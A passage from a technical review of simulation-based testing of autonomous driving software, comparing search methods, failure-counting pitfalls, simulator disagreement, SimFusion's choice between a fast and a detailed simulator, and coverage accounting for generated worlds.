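A search that rewards closeness tends to keep returning to the same near miss. *From Conflicts to Collisions*, published in February 2026, plotted 100 consecutive steps of AV-Fuzzer and found that most of the collisions were of one type. The paper proposes searching in two stages. The first looks for *conflicts*, in which the tested car and another car reach the same spot within 3 seconds of each other, and its fitness function is the number of conflicts. After five rounds, the second stage takes the scenario with the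 most conflicts and spends five rounds trying to turn them into collisions. The other car speeds up if it would reach the spot after the tested car and slows down if it would get there before.

The experiment ran Apollo on a straight road with two other cars. Each method had 1,600 search steps, and the table gives averages over three runs.

| | Two-stage search | AV-Fuzzer | MOSAT |
|---|---|---|---|
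| Steps to the first collision | 12 | 13 | 7 |
| Collisions | 310 | 302 | 266 |
| Distinct collision types | 11 | 5 | 9 |
| Steps until all those types had appeared | 1,045 | 699 | 802 |

The two-stage search and AV-Fuzzer are nearly equal by the first two measures, but one found more than twice as many types of collision as the other. AV-Fuzzer had found all its types after 699 steps. Assuming a constant collision rate, it caused about 170 more collisions after that, so more than half of its collisions repeated types it had already found.

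Ranking by total collisions can even put two methods in the wrong order. When the researchers removed the conflict stage from their search, it caused 197 collisions, far fewer than AV-Fuzzer, but these were of 7 types, compared with 5 for AV-Fuzzer.

The number of steps to the first collision is no better a guide, because it varies so much between runs. In a second experiment, which used the whole map, the two-stage search took 11, 12 and 36 steps, an average of 20. It therefore looked slower than Legend, a tool that builds scenarios from accident reports, which took 11. Over the full campaign, however, the two-stage search found 178 collisions of 13 types, while Legend found 110 of 11 types.

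The number of collision types is also uncertain, because the researchers sorted the collisions by eye, according to how the vehicles moved, and their own method was among those compared. In one type, a car starts to merge into Apollo's lane and then turns back. In another, a car merges to pass a stopped vehicle and stays slow. Apollo fails to brake in time in both, so one repair might fix both. Sorting errors are unlikely to explain the whole difference between 11 types and 5. The difference between 11 and MOSAT's 9 is less certain, because single runs of the two-stage search found between 9 and 12.

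*Automatic Testing of Interacting Autonomous Vehicles* (Cavaleri, Gambi and colleagues, 2026) moves further away from closeness as a target. Its tool, EVITA, fills a scenario with several cars that all run the tested software. It looks for *interactions*, moments when a car changes its planned path in response to another vehicle, a traffic light or a sign. The search rewards many different interactions and penalises extra cars. Cavaleri, Gambi and colleagues report that EVITA triggered a wider variety of interactions than DoppelTest, which also tests several cars at once. This variety may expose more weaknesses, but it does not have to, as Neelofar and Aleti found for other diversity measures.

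### 200 failures, 12 patterns

Sorting hundreds of collisions by eye is slow. Humeniuk, Hamdaqa and colleagues automated the work in *Dynasto* (March 2026). They tested two small neural-network drivers in a two-dimensional motorway simulator, so their numbers are weak evidence about Apollo or Autoware, but the problem of grouping collisions is the same.

Dynasto first uses reinforcement learning to train an adversary that drives the only other car on the road. A genetic algorithm then replays the manoeuvres that caused failures, starting from different positions, speeds and lanes. Training gets 3,000 of the 4,000 test episodes and the genetic algorithm gets the rest.

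A collision counts only if the other car kept a safe distance when it began its manoeuvre. With both cars at 25 metres per second, that distance is 10 metres: a fixed 5 metres plus the 5 metres the tested car travels during an assumed 0.2-second reaction time. If the car cutting in is 5 metres per second slower, the distance rises to 32.5 metres. The rule removes many unfair collisions but still allows some aggressive driving, since 10 metres at 25 metres per second is a gap of only 0.4 seconds.

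To remove near-copies, Humeniuk and colleagues compared the relative positions and speeds of the two cars over the eight time steps before each collision. This left about 200 unique failures per driver. They then described each failure as a sequence of events, such as a cut-in followed by braking and a collision, and counted the insertions, deletions or substitutions needed to turn one sequence into another. A clustering algorithm grouped failures with similar sequences into about 12 patterns per driver. They watched the recordings and found that in most patterns the driver either changed lanes unsafely or failed to slow down for a vehicle ahead.

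One campaign thus yields 200 failures, 12 patterns or two main problems, depending on how finely the tester groups the failures. An engineer might start repairs from the two problems and use the 12 patterns to check the repairs. None of these numbers is a count of faults in the driver, and the number of patterns depends on the clustering settings. Humeniuk and colleagues adjusted the settings until the clustering matched the seven groups into which they had already sorted about 100 failures.

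Their method of comparison also counts uneventful time steps, so a failure with three extra quiet steps before the crash is three edits away from the original. But replacing a cut-in by the other car with one by the tested car is only one edit, even though it changes which car made the manoeuvre.

The same caution applies to *Neural Network Guided Evolutionary Fuzzing for Finding Traffic Violations of Autonomous Vehicles* (2021), which reports that its tool, AutoFuzz, found hundreds of "unique" violations.

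Humeniuk and colleagues also tested the genetic algorithm's contribution by replacing it with random starting conditions. The genetic algorithm found significantly more failures, 31% more for one of the drivers. It also found about 10% more patterns on average, but this difference was not statistically significant. Many of the extra failures were therefore further examples of patterns that random sampling also found. Both versions replayed manoeuvres the adversary had learned, so even the random version had a good deal of guidance.

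### Red lights, lanes and wrong labels

The tools also differ in which events they count as failures. *SimADFuzz* (2024) reports 32 more violations than AV-Fuzzer and 27 more than DriveFuzz, but it found only four collisions in total, so most of its violations must be of other kinds, such as leaving the lane.

In *Bug2Scenario*, Cao, Mao and colleagues (2026) ran DriveFuzz 1,000 times on Autoware, and 169 runs broke at least one rule. Many of those runs broke several, so the violation labels add up to more than 169.

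| Label | Runs | Share of the 169 failing runs |
|---|---|---|
| Ran a red light | 150 | 89% |
| Left its lane | 76 | 45% |
| Collided | 23 | 14% |
| Got stuck | 10 | 6% |

The failure rate of this campaign is 16.9%, or about one failure in six runs. Collisions alone occurred about once in 43 runs. Running a red light is also a serious failure, but a single weakness in how Autoware handles traffic lights could account for most of the 150 labels. The audit doesn't establish how many separate faults there were.

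Some labels were also wrong. In 13 of the 169 runs, the labels did not match DriveFuzz's own records, and Cao and colleagues marked 19 runs as uncertain. If these groups don't overlap, almost one failing run in five had a doubtful label. One run had labels for a collision, a lane departure and getting stuck, but its record confirmed only the collision.

Even a correct label describes only the symptom of a failure, not its cause. Cao and colleagues took 30 of the failures and had language models write variations of each, intended to make Autoware fail again for the same reason. A developer could rerun these variations after a software update to check whether a fix works. Autoware broke a rule in 94 of the 180 variations, but reviewers who studied the videos and logs could confirm the original cause in only 65. In the other 29, the car may have failed for a different reason.

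When the language models received only a summary of the scenario and the failure label, without an analysis of the cause, 87 variations broke a rule and reviewers confirmed 53 of them. The difference between 65 and 53 could be due to chance (*p* = 0.104). In one of these cases, the car originally collided with an object in its path, and the variation made it run a red light instead.

Counting by label can therefore hide faults as well as over-count them, just like counting "unique" crashes in ordinary fuzzing.

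### Guided search against random testing

A failure count shows how well a search works only when compared with the number of failures random testing would find. The Apollo experiment in *From Conflicts to Collisions* has no random baseline, but its first scenarios are random, and the three methods found their first collision after 7 to 13 steps on average. This suggests, very roughly, that one in ten random scenarios would have ended in a collision. The guided searches later averaged about one collision in five scenarios, which would be only a twofold gain.

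A baseline can also mislead if it is treated unfairly. *Many-Objective Reinforcement Learning for Online Testing of DNN-Enabled Systems* (2022) introduced MORLOT, a tool that controls a car and a pedestrian near the tested car to try to make the tested car break six requirements. Giamattei and colleagues, whose replication an earlier section mentions, checked MORLOT's reported advantage over random testing on TransFuser, a neural network that drives in CARLA. In the code, they found that under the same setting, MORLOT detected collisions with a collision sensor, while random testing had to rely on measured distances, which often stayed slightly above zero even when the cars touched.

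They ran random testing both ways, with 20 four-hour campaigns for each method and route. The table gives the average number of violations per campaign.

| Route | MORLOT | Random, with collision sensor | Random, distances only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight road | 6.15 | 6.20 | 1.70 |
| Left turn | 16.35 | 15.35 | 5.50 |
| Right turn | 5.45 | 5.30 | 1.10 |

MORLOT's apparent advantage came entirely from the oracle. Over the three routes combined, the advantage falls from a factor of 3.4 to 4%, and the remaining difference is not statistically significant.

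Giamattei and colleagues also worked out why MORLOT had learned so little. MORLOT stores its experience in a table with one row for each situation, which it describes by 19 precise numbers. The same 19 numbers almost never occur twice, so the tool could rarely use what it had stored. It also spent much of its time trying to make the car hit fixed objects such as traffic signs. Getting close to these objects earned high rewards, but MORLOT never made the car hit one in any of the 60 campaigns.

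They then replaced the table with a neural network, which can generalise between similar situations, and gave it a single goal, a collision with the car in front. The reward at each step was one divided by the distance between the cars, with a large bonus for a collision. The new agent caused about twice as many collisions as random testing on the straight road and the right turn. It caused significantly fewer than random testing on the left turn, where it learned to bring the cars close together without making them collide. On the right turn, the same behaviour usually led to a crash.

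In most of the collisions, the car in front stopped partly in TransFuser's lane, often after hitting an obstacle, and TransFuser drove into it. The better agent had mainly learned to produce this situation more often, so although it caused twice as many collisions, it did not necessarily find twice as many weaknesses.

### Cross-entropy against reinforcement learning

Some studies compare two guided methods. *Reinforcement Learning for Falsification of Dynamic Driving Scenarios* (Chang, Vargas and colleagues, 2026) compares the cross-entropy method, described in the previous section, with a reinforcement-learning agent. The attacker had to make the cars behind it crash into each other while staying safe itself. Those cars used a formula for adaptive cruise control and lane changes, not a complete driving stack. Each method had 1,000 samples, and the results are averages over four runs. The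 last column is calculated from the other two.

| Scenario and method | Crashes found | Seconds per simulation | Seconds per crash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single lane, cross-entropy | 528 | 3.6 | 7 |
| Single lane, reinforcement learning | 104 | 7.3 | 70 |
| Several lanes, cross-entropy | 118 | 2.2 | 19 |
| Several lanes, reinforcement learning | 155 | 7.2 | 47 |

The cross-entropy method took less time than reinforcement learning in both scenarios. Chang and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning is more efficient on the multi-lane road, which is true per simulation, but each of its simulations took more than three times as long.

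The other measures gave mixed results. On the single-lane road, the crashes that reinforcement learning found were spread more evenly over the possible kinds, but they scored lower for severity. On the multi-lane road, they scored higher for severity, and each method did better on one of the two measures of spread.

*Reinforcement Learning for Testing Interdependent Requirements in Autonomous Vehicles* (Wu, Lu and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar trade-off between two kinds of reinforcement learning. The agent that kept its goals separate tended to find more violations, and more varied ones, while the agent that added its goals into a single reward tended to find more severe ones. Comparing the agents only by the number of violations would therefore favour the first, even when the aim is to find the most severe violations.

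### Does a search for the worst cases cover the rest?

Many evolutionary tools, including EVITA, use *Pareto optimisation* to handle several scores at once. It discards any test that another test beats on at least one score and at least matches on the others. Sorokin, Safin and Nejati (2024) argue in *Can Search-Based Testing with Pareto Optimization Effectively Cover Failure-Revealing Test Inputs?* that this is a poor way to find the full range of failures.

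One example is an automated parking system that has to avoid a pedestrian. The search scores each test by how close the car came to the pedestrian and how fast it was moving at that moment. Suppose a test fails if the car passes within 1 metre at more than 0.5 metres per second. The car passes 0.8 metres away at 1 metre per second in one test, and 0.3 metres away at 2 metres per second in another. Both tests fail, but the car is closer and faster in the second, so the search drops the first, even if it shows a different weakness.

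A Pareto search keeps only the tests along a curve, where the car can't come any closer without going slower. Because the failing tests fill an area, even a perfect search keeps only a small fraction of them.

To measure how well a search covers the range of failures, Sorokin and colleagues ran tests on an even grid over all possible inputs and kept the ones that failed. They then averaged the distance from each of these known failures to the nearest test the search had found. If the known failures lie at positions 0, 1, 2 and 3 and a search finds only the one at 0, the average is 1.5. Finding a hundred more at 0 doesn't change the average, but finding the one at 3 lowers it to 0.5. The average has an advantage over a count of failures, because duplicates would raise the count.

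One study compared random testing with NSGA-II, a widely used evolutionary algorithm, under three definitions of failure. On a parking system, random testing covered the failures better under one definition and equally well under the other two. On a program that reads handwritten digits, random testing did better under all three. Rewarding NSGA-II for diversity reduced its disadvantage by 52% on average, but it still did not beat random testing. Neither did an algorithm that moves a swarm of candidate tests towards the best ones found so far.

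The parking system had only three inputs (the car's speed, the pedestrian's speed and the moment the pedestrian started walking), so random tests cover the space quickly. In a scenario with 80 entries, random tests might miss most of the failing regions, but checking this with an even grid would take too many tests to run. The experiment is therefore good evidence against Pareto search for small problems, but weaker evidence against it for complete driving stacks.

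### When guidance pays

Guided search has also beaten random testing on a complete stack. *LawBreaker* (2022) tests whether Apollo obeys traffic laws, which it translates into formulas with a continuous score. Its fuzzer and a random generator each got 420 tests per run, and the fuzzer did better on both versions of Apollo tested. The comparison used a list of 82 possible violations, so repeating the same violation should not inflate the result much. However, each method had only four runs, which is few for comparing randomised algorithms.

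The score probably matters more than the type of algorithm. Guidance helps when a better score usually means a failure is near, as on TransFuser's right turn, but can do harm otherwise, as on the left turn. The search also needs enough time to learn. Giamattei and colleagues' agent did no better than random testing for the first 50 minutes of each four-hour campaign, because it was still mostly trying random actions. In a one-hour campaign, it would have had little advantage on any route.

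As in the ICST contest, frequent failures also limit the possible gain, so evolutionary search has more to offer when failures are rare.

Guidance is most useful for collecting many examples of a failure, for example when an engineer wants to know exactly how late another car must brake before Apollo hits it. The evidence that it helps find new kinds of failure is mixed. The two-stage search did well because it changed what earned a high score, but Dynasto's genetic algorithm had no clear advantage over random starting conditions.

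## Splitting tests between a fast and a detailed simulator (SimFusion)

The same scenario can end in a crash in one simulator and safely in another, and repeated runs in a single simulator can also give different results. A search that relies on one run in one simulator will therefore report some failures that nobody can reproduce. *SimFusion* (Sorokin, Dinler and colleagues, 2026) divides testing between a fast, simplified simulator and a slower, more detailed one. It runs a scenario in the fast simulator if a learned model predicts that both would give the same verdict, and otherwise in the detailed one. It counts only *confirmed failures*, meaning failures that occur in the detailed simulator.

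### When two simulators disagree

In *Digital Twins Are Not Monozygotic* (2020), Borg, Ben Abdessalem and colleagues tested a camera system that warns drivers of pedestrians. They ran the same evolutionary search in two commercial simulators, PreScan and Pro-SiVIC, with one car on a straight road and one pedestrian crossing it. A scenario was a violation if the car hit or nearly hit the pedestrian and the system had failed to detect the danger. They then ran the 400 scenarios from each simulator in the other one.

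| Where the search ran | Violations | Also violations in the other simulator |
|---|---|---|
| PreScan | 229 | 78 (34%) |
| Pro-SiVIC | 236 | 212 (90%) |

Of the 151 PreScan violations that did not recur, 106 disappeared because the car and the pedestrian no longer came close to each other. In the other 45 they did come close, but the system detected the pedestrian. The conditions that led to violations also differed between the two simulators. In PreScan, most violations happened when the car drove faster than 68 km/h, while in Pro-SiVIC most depended on the pedestrian's direction and speed. An engineer would therefore have started the repair in a different place depending on which simulator they used.

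Differences can be larger when one simulator leaves out part of the physics. Many fast simulators move a car exactly as its software commands, even on a slippery road. *SceneFactory-3D* (Zhu, Tian and colleagues, 2026) instead calculates the forces at each wheel. With the same traffic and driving software, lowering the friction coefficient from 1 to 0.18 reduced the rate at which cars got past a lane closure by 18% and raised driving risk by up to 29%. A simulator without tyre forces could miss both effects.

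### When repeated runs disagree

Osikowicz, McMinn and Shin (2025), in *Empirically Evaluating Flaky Tests for Autonomous Driving Systems in Simulated Environments*, ran 128 scenarios ten times each in CARLA. Their driver was a neural network whose own randomness they controlled. In 40 scenarios (31%), the violations still differed between runs. In one, the tested car met another car at a four-way stop and got through safely in some runs, but in others the two cars blocked each other or collided. Osikowicz and colleagues suspect that tiny differences in position, for example from rounding, can grow into completely different behaviour. Another likely cause is parallel tasks that finish in a varying order.

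MetaDrive, a simpler simulator, gave identical results in all ten runs of each of 200 scenarios, though with a different driver. A fast simulator can thus be more repeatable than a detailed one but less realistic. *Delta Debugging for Cyber-Physical Systems with Flaky Test Executions* (2026) points out that the tested system may make random choices even in a perfectly repeatable simulator.

Unstable results can change a failure count a great deal. In *Evaluating the Impact of Flaky Simulators on Testing Autonomous Driving Systems*, Amini, Naseri and Nejati (2023) tested the driver that comes with BeamNG, another detailed simulator. When they ran 1,000 random tests ten times each, 669 tests broke the lane-keeping rule in some runs but not in others. Random testing counted 240 lane-keeping failures when each test ran once, and 669 when each test ran ten times and the worst result was kept.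 The second total was 2.8 times as high but took ten times as many simulations, so repeating the tests found fewer failures per simulation. On a plain one-lane road without traffic, only about 1% of tests in the same simulator had mixed results.

One remedy is to run every scenario in several simulators. In *Simulator Ensembles for Trustworthy Autonomous Driving Systems Testing*, Sorokin, Biagiola and Stocco (2025) searched for roads on which lane-keeping systems fail, using two simulators at once and favouring roads on which both gave similar results. They then reran some of the failures five times in each simulator the search had not used, and counted a failure as valid only if it recurred every time. On average, 70% of the failures found with two simulators were valid, compared with 47% of those found with one. But for one of the three systems, the best single-simulator search found about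 as many valid failures as the best pair did, along with more invalid ones.

Running two detailed simulators for every scenario roughly doubles the computation. SimFusion tries to reduce the computation instead.

### Choosing a simulator for each scenario

The detailed simulator computes sensor readings and vehicle physics. The fast one gives the driving software the true positions of other road users and computes the car's motion with a simple formula. SimFusion chooses between the two before each test, whereas the backward algorithm, described earlier, finds a failure in a fast simulator and then transfers it to a detailed one.

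To prepare, the tester runs a sample of scenarios in both simulators and labels each one "agree" or "disagree", depending on whether the two verdicts match. A classifier learns from these labels. For a new scenario *s*, it takes the scenario's parameters, such as the speeds of the car and the pedestrian, and estimates *C*(*s*), the probability that the simulators agree. The search then follows a fixed rule:

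- if *C*(*s*) > 0.8, run *s* in the fast simulator
- otherwise, run *s* in the detailed simulator

A scenario with an estimate of 0.7 therefore runs in the detailed simulator, even though the two simulators would probably agree on it. A higher threshold would send more scenarios to the detailed simulator, which would take more time but miss fewer failures. The rest of the method is an ordinary evolutionary search, in which scores from both simulators determine which scenarios become parents.

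A surrogate model predicts a score, such as how close the car will come to a pedestrian, which depends on perception, planning, control and physics together. The agreement classifier has an easier task because it only predicts whether the two simulators will give the same verdict. If the car is slow and the pedestrian is far away, both simulators will almost certainly return a pass, whether the closest distance is 8 metres or 12. The driving software also still runs in every test, so the verdict never comes from a prediction.

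The classifier's scores are weak evidence that it is easy to predict whether the simulators will agree. Its F₁ score, which combines precision and recall, was 0.87 and 0.86 in two scenarios and 0.75 in the third, but Sorokin, Dinler and colleagues don't state whether they calculated it for "agree" or "disagree" predictions. If it was for "agree", a rule that always predicts agreement would score about 0.88 on one driving stack and 0.77 on the other, because the simulators agreed on 78.5% and 62.3% of the sampled scenarios.

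### False alarms and missed failures

A scenario that fails in the fast simulator but passes in the detailed one is a false alarm. The search may spend time on variations of this harmless scenario, but a confirmation run removes it from the final count. The search misses a failure when a scenario passes in the fast simulator but would fail in the detailed one, because nobody reruns the passes.

Sorokin, Dinler and colleagues therefore treat missed failures as the more serious error. Their threshold does not fully reflect this because they chose it with the *Youden index*, an equally weighted sum of the share of agreements and the share of disagreements that the classifier recognises.

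It is unclear which error was more common before the classifier was used. According to the paper's text, missed failures were more common, but its precision and recall figures imply that false alarms were. For every failure that occurred in both simulators, the figures imply about 14 false alarms and 8 missed failures on one stack, and about 10 and 3 on the other. Either way, the fast simulator predicts failures poorly and passes much better.

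The classifier reduced missed failures but did not eliminate them. When the researchers reran a sample of fast-simulator passes in the detailed simulator, 20% failed in one scenario and 16% in another. In the first scenario, each campaign ran about 170 tests in the fast simulator, so it may have missed up to 34 failures in addition to the 247 it found.

### Twice as many confirmed failures

The experiments covered two driving stacks and three scenarios. Autoware Mini, a small version of Autoware, had to brake for a crossing pedestrian in one scenario and respond to a car cutting in front of it in another, with CARLA as the detailed simulator. FrenetiX, a motion planner from the Technical University of Munich, had to change lanes on a busy highway, with BeamNG as the detailed simulator and CommonRoad as the fast one. Software from *MultiDrive* (Kaufeld, Moller and colleagues, 2025) kept the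 highway scenarios consistent across both simulators.

The oracles differed between tests. The braking test failed if the car came within 1 metre of the pedestrian while moving, and the cut-in test failed if the time to collision fell below 0.5 seconds. The highway test failed if the car came within half a metre of another vehicle or ended more than 2 metres from its goal, so some highway failures involved no danger of a crash.

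All methods used the same evolutionary algorithm, NSGA-II, and ran six campaigns per scenario. Campaigns lasted 3 hours for braking, 2.5 hours for the cut-in and 6 hours for the highway. The study took more than 27,000 simulator runs.

The surrogate baseline follows a method by Jodat and colleagues. A model trained on the detailed runs predicts each scenario's score, with a margin equal to the model's average error. If the full range within that margin of the prediction lies on one side of the failure threshold, the search uses the prediction instead of running a simulation. With a threshold of 1 metre and a margin of 0.5 metres, a predicted distance of 3 metres counts as a pass, while a prediction of 1.2 metres requires a detailed run.

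The table gives the average number of confirmed failures per campaign.

| Scenario | Fast simulator only | Detailed simulator only | Surrogate | SimFusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Braking | 17 | 76 | 164 | 247 |
| Cut-in | 0 | 129 | 88 | 177 |
| Highway | 6 | 16 | 37 | 44 |

Averaged over the three scenarios, SimFusion found 2.1 times as many confirmed failures as the detailed simulator alone and 1.6 times as many as the surrogate search. The ratio to the detailed simulator ranges from 1.4 for the cut-in to 3.2 for braking. The fast simulator alone ran about 612 cut-in tests per campaign and found no confirmed failures, so an unconfirmed count from it would have been useless.

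SimFusion's advantage over the surrogate on the highway is doubtful. Sorokin, Dinler and colleagues describe it as statistically significant with a large effect, but their results for the individual campaigns don't support this. Of the 36 pairs of campaigns, SimFusion won 19 and tied 2, which gives an Â₁₂ of only 0.56. The surrogate had three poor campaigns, but its two best beat every SimFusion campaign.

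### Where the gain came from

SimFusion ran 3,085 tests in the detailed simulator, 31% fewer than the 4,500 run by the search that used only that simulator. But these were still about 62% of SimFusion's tests, and the fast simulator was only 1.8 times as fast in the braking scenario. SimFusion therefore ran only 14% more braking tests than the detailed-only search, and slightly fewer cut-in tests.

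Most of the gain came from a higher failure rate. In the braking scenario, 60% of SimFusion's tests were confirmed failures, compared with 21% for the detailed simulator alone. Saving time on uneventful scenarios can't explain this difference. Sorokin, Dinler and colleagues suggest that the two simulators score the same scenarios differently and that the search benefits from using both. They did not test this explanation separately.

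SimFusion found 17% more failures on Autoware Mini and 22% more on FrenetiX than a version that chose the simulator at random instead of using the classifier. The paper attributes SimFusion's gains to the classifier, but the classifier appears to account for only part of them. On the highway, the random choice would have found about 2.2 times as many failures as the detailed simulator alone, and about as many as the surrogate search.

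The failures also differed in variety. In the braking scenario, the surrogate search found more than twice as many failures as the detailed simulator alone, but it reached only 11% of the failure clusters, compared with 60% for the detailed simulator alone and 94% for SimFusion. SimFusion's failures were less evenly spread than those from the detailed simulator alone (0.43 versus 0.80 on the evenness scale), so many of its 247 failures probably resemble one another.

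### 44, 62 or 152 seconds per failure

In the braking scenario, SimFusion found a confirmed failure every 44 seconds on average. This excludes the 7.4 hours it took to run the training scenarios in both simulators. Sorokin, Dinler and colleagues spread those hours over their six campaigns, which raises the figure to 62 seconds. They report 99 seconds for the surrogate, including its training. The last row of the table shows the result when all the training time is counted in a single campaign.

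| Training time | SimFusion | Surrogate | Detailed simulator only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left out | 44 s | 66 s | 142 s |
| Shared by six campaigns | 62 s | 99 s | 142 s |
| Charged to one campaign | 152 s | about 265 s | 142 s |

SimFusion is 1.5 or 1.6 times as fast as the surrogate when training is treated the same way for both. Comparing 44 with 99 would give a ratio of 2.3, because it would count training only for the surrogate.

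For a single campaign, SimFusion is slightly slower than the detailed simulator alone. It finds 247 failures in 10.4 hours, while the detailed simulator would find about 264 in that time at its average rate. SimFusion becomes faster in the second campaign if the tester can reuse the classifier.

The surrogate's training time is hard to explain, because it is longer than SimFusion's even though the surrogate learns only from the detailed half of the same data. The difference between 66 and 99 seconds adds up to about 9 hours over six campaigns, compared with 7.4 hours for SimFusion. The surrogate's true figure may therefore be lower than 99 seconds. None of SimFusion's figures include the detailed runs that confirm failures from the fast simulator.

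### Reusing the classifier

The six campaigns that share the training time were repeats of one search on unchanged software. Researchers need such repeats for their statistics, but a developer is more likely to start a new campaign after changing the software. A new planner may brake earlier or follow a different path, which can change where the simulators agree. The experiments don't show how well an old classifier works on a new version of the software. Each classifier is also specific to one scenario and one pair of simulators, so a tester with 50 scenarios might have to collect training data 50 times.

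The scenarios also had few parameters, with three for braking, four for the cut-in and about ten for the highway. The researchers sampled 592 scenarios in total to learn where the simulators agree. That many samples would cover very little of a scenario with 80 entries, like the one in the previous section. Their comparison also has no purely random search. In the earlier parking experiment, which had three inputs like the braking scenario, random testing covered the failures at least as well as NSGA-II.

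### Confirmed in a simulator

Failures are confirmed in CARLA or BeamNG, and both may differ from the road. Preliminary experiments for SimFusion found no substantial instability, but work by Osikowicz and colleagues and by Amini and colleagues shows that both simulators can be unstable with other drivers and scenarios. A failure caused by a flaw in the detailed simulator would still count as confirmed. If the fast and detailed simulators both leave out the cause of a real failure, such as a worn tyre, the test will pass in both and the search will never find the failure.

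A second detailed simulator would provide a stronger check. *Two is Better Than One* (2023) found that combining the results of two simulators predicted the failures of a small physical car's digital twin better than using either simulator alone, although the twin was itself a simulation. Rerunning SimFusion's 247 braking failures once each, at 30 seconds per run, would take about two hours, two-thirds as long as the search.

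## Counting valid failures in generated worlds (WM-Cov)

The simulators in the previous section compute motion and images from formulas that engineers wrote. World models, which Xu and colleagues used to predict how an episode would unfold, learn from recorded data. In tests of camera-driven cars, a world model takes recent camera images and the car's planned movement and generates the images the car would see next. The car reacts to these images, and the cycle repeats. Developers call this a *closed-loop* test because each decision affects what the car sees afterwards. World models suit *end-to-end* driving models, which go directly from sensor data to driving decisions and therefore need realistic images at every step.

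With a world model, testers can easily request rare situations. *Xiaomi Auto World Model 2.0* (2026) shows generated scenes of a horse in city traffic and rocks rolling onto a mountain road. But a crash in a generated world may be an *artefact*, caused by an error in the generator rather than by the car's driving. Oefinger, Schäfer and colleagues (2026), in *Validate the Dream Before You Trust Its Verdict*, point out that ordinary simulation tests an unproven driver in a validated simulator, whereas a world model is itself unproven.

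### Generated traffic and generated images

Some generators produce only the traffic. *TeraSim* (Sun, Yan and colleagues, 2025) builds on the Michigan method, which mixes attacks into ordinary traffic, and extends it to pedestrians, cyclists and construction zones. Each hazard has a trigger, a behaviour and a probability. For example, a driver who comes within 20 metres of a car that is at least 5 metres per second slower has some probability of failing to brake. TeraSim runs on SUMO and can connect to CARLA for sensor data and to Autoware as the tested driver.

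In one run, a car cut in front of Autoware, which braked to a complete stop. Autoware then accelerated so cautiously that the car behind hit it. Sun and colleagues acknowledge that Autoware was not the main cause, but argue that its slow recovery contributed. They also estimated from about 6,000 episodes that Autoware's planner crashes about four times per 1,000 miles, roughly 2,000 times as often as a human driver. This estimate excludes perception errors because the planner received the true positions of other road users.

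*DriveArena* (Yang, Wen and colleagues, 2024) also generates the camera images. A Traffic Manager moves the cars and checks for collisions, while a network called World Dreamer draws the views around the agent's car every half second. A badly drawn image therefore can't register as a collision by itself, but it can lead the agent to cause one.

Yang and colleagues ran UniAD, an end-to-end driving model, on real images and on generated versions of the same scenes. On the generated images, its score for detecting objects fell from 37.98 to 16.06, but its planning score barely changed, from 0.910 to 0.902. They attribute the stable planning score partly to UniAD's heavy reliance on the car's own motion. In closed-loop tests on four routes, UniAD completed only 13.7% of a route on average and mostly failed at the first turn. The generated images, the driving model or both could have caused these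 failures.

### Closed-loop tests in 2026

Tests in generated worlds can reveal problems that don't show up on recorded drives. In *Beyond the Benchmark*, Zhu, Qu and colleagues (2026) trained a planner further and raised its score on recorded drives from 0.698 to 0.809. But in a generated world, its success rate fell from 82.2% to 78.1%, and its collision rate rose from 4.4% to 12.2%. A small speed error hardly affects the score of one planned path, but it accumulates when the car replans repeatedly.

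Developers also use world models to replay known failures. *X-World 1.6* (2026) starts from a recording of the moments before a failure and lets the driving model take over, which helps engineers diagnose the failure and check later software versions. *Gen-NCAP* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) offers a benchmark of 300 interactive scenarios covering eight types of unusual situation.

*NVIDIA OmniDreams* (2026) tested four driving models in 501 scenes, both in a world model and in a simulator that reconstructs recorded scenes. Both simulators ranked the models in the same order by total rate of collisions and road departures. This is encouraging but limited evidence, because three of the four were the same model with four, two and one cameras, so their order was easy to predict. The generated video also became less realistic over each 20-second run. Its distance from real footage rose from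 95.5 in the first five seconds to 268.4 in the last five.

A world model can produce realistic video without correctly following the driving commands it is given. Oefinger and colleagues gave two world models, Vista and Epona, 400 driving commands each. Vista's videos looked more like real footage, but they showed the commanded manoeuvre in 33% of cases, compared with 54% for Epona. On average, the car in the video stayed within half a lane's width of the commanded path for 1.6 seconds with Vista and 3.2 seconds with Epona. DriveArena avoids this drift because its Traffic Manager tracks the car's position.

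### Requested, realised and valid

In *WM-Cov*, Cui, Wu and colleagues propose a way to decide which generated episodes count as evidence. They distinguish the conditions a tester requests, those the generator realises, and those for which there is valid evidence. Suppose a tester requests ten conditions, such as a pedestrian crossing on a rainy night. If the generator produces eight of them, realised coverage is 80%. If only five of those eight have at least one plausible episode that is neither an artefact nor a duplicate, valid coverage is 50%.

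Each episode also gets a label. A collision with a driver who plausibly fails to yield is a valid failure. An emergency stop at a gap in the digital map is an artefact. A daytime scene with only cars is a *conditioning failure* if the tester requested the rainy crossing. Cui and colleagues call the share of valid failures, the measure introduced earlier, *valid-evidence precision*. They calculate it as VF / (VF + AI), where VF is the number of valid failures and AI is the number of all invalid cases. The formula excludes duplicates and valid episodes without a failure.

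In a made-up example, two generators each run 1,000 episodes with the same car, and both realise every requested condition.

| | Generator A | Generator B |
|---|---|---|
| Crashes | 200 | 90 |
| Artefacts | 130 | 10 |
| Duplicates | 40 | 20 |
| Valid failures | 30 | 60 |
| Valid-evidence precision | 0.19 | 0.86 |
| Review time per valid failure, at 5 minutes per crash | 33 minutes | 7.5 minutes |

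A is more than twice as efficient as B at finding raw crashes, but only half as efficient at finding valid failures. B's advantage on valid failures grows when the tester includes the time people spend reviewing crashes.

### 304 of 360 requests

Cui and colleagues applied their accounting to DriveArena with two driving models, UniAD and VAD. They requested runs of 5 and 7.5 seconds under six descriptions, including fog at dawn and a lane closure, with 15 requests for each combination.

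| Driving model and length of run | Requests | Fully realised |
|---|---|---|
| UniAD, 5 s | 90 | 84 |
| UniAD, 7.5 s | 90 | 58 |
| VAD, 5 s | 90 | 90 |
| VAD, 7.5 s | 90 | 72 |
| Total | 360 | 304 (84%) |

The other 56 requests produced partial records. UniAD does much worse than VAD in the longer runs mainly because of one combination, the default cloudy weather, in which it never responded. That combination accounts for 15 of UniAD's 32 partial records, and without it UniAD's share is 77%, close to VAD's 80%. In a second set of 80 requests with different starting cars, 74 were fully realised. This set included the same combination, but UniAD's failure to respond did not recur, so cloudy weather was probably not the cause.

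These results measure how reliably the whole chain of software produced a complete run. The study did not independently check how well the images followed their visual instructions, so a run could count as fully realised even if the requested fog wasn't visible. It also reports no valid failures for DriveArena, so the precision formula remains untested on crashes from a world model that generates images.

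### Dangerous-looking events

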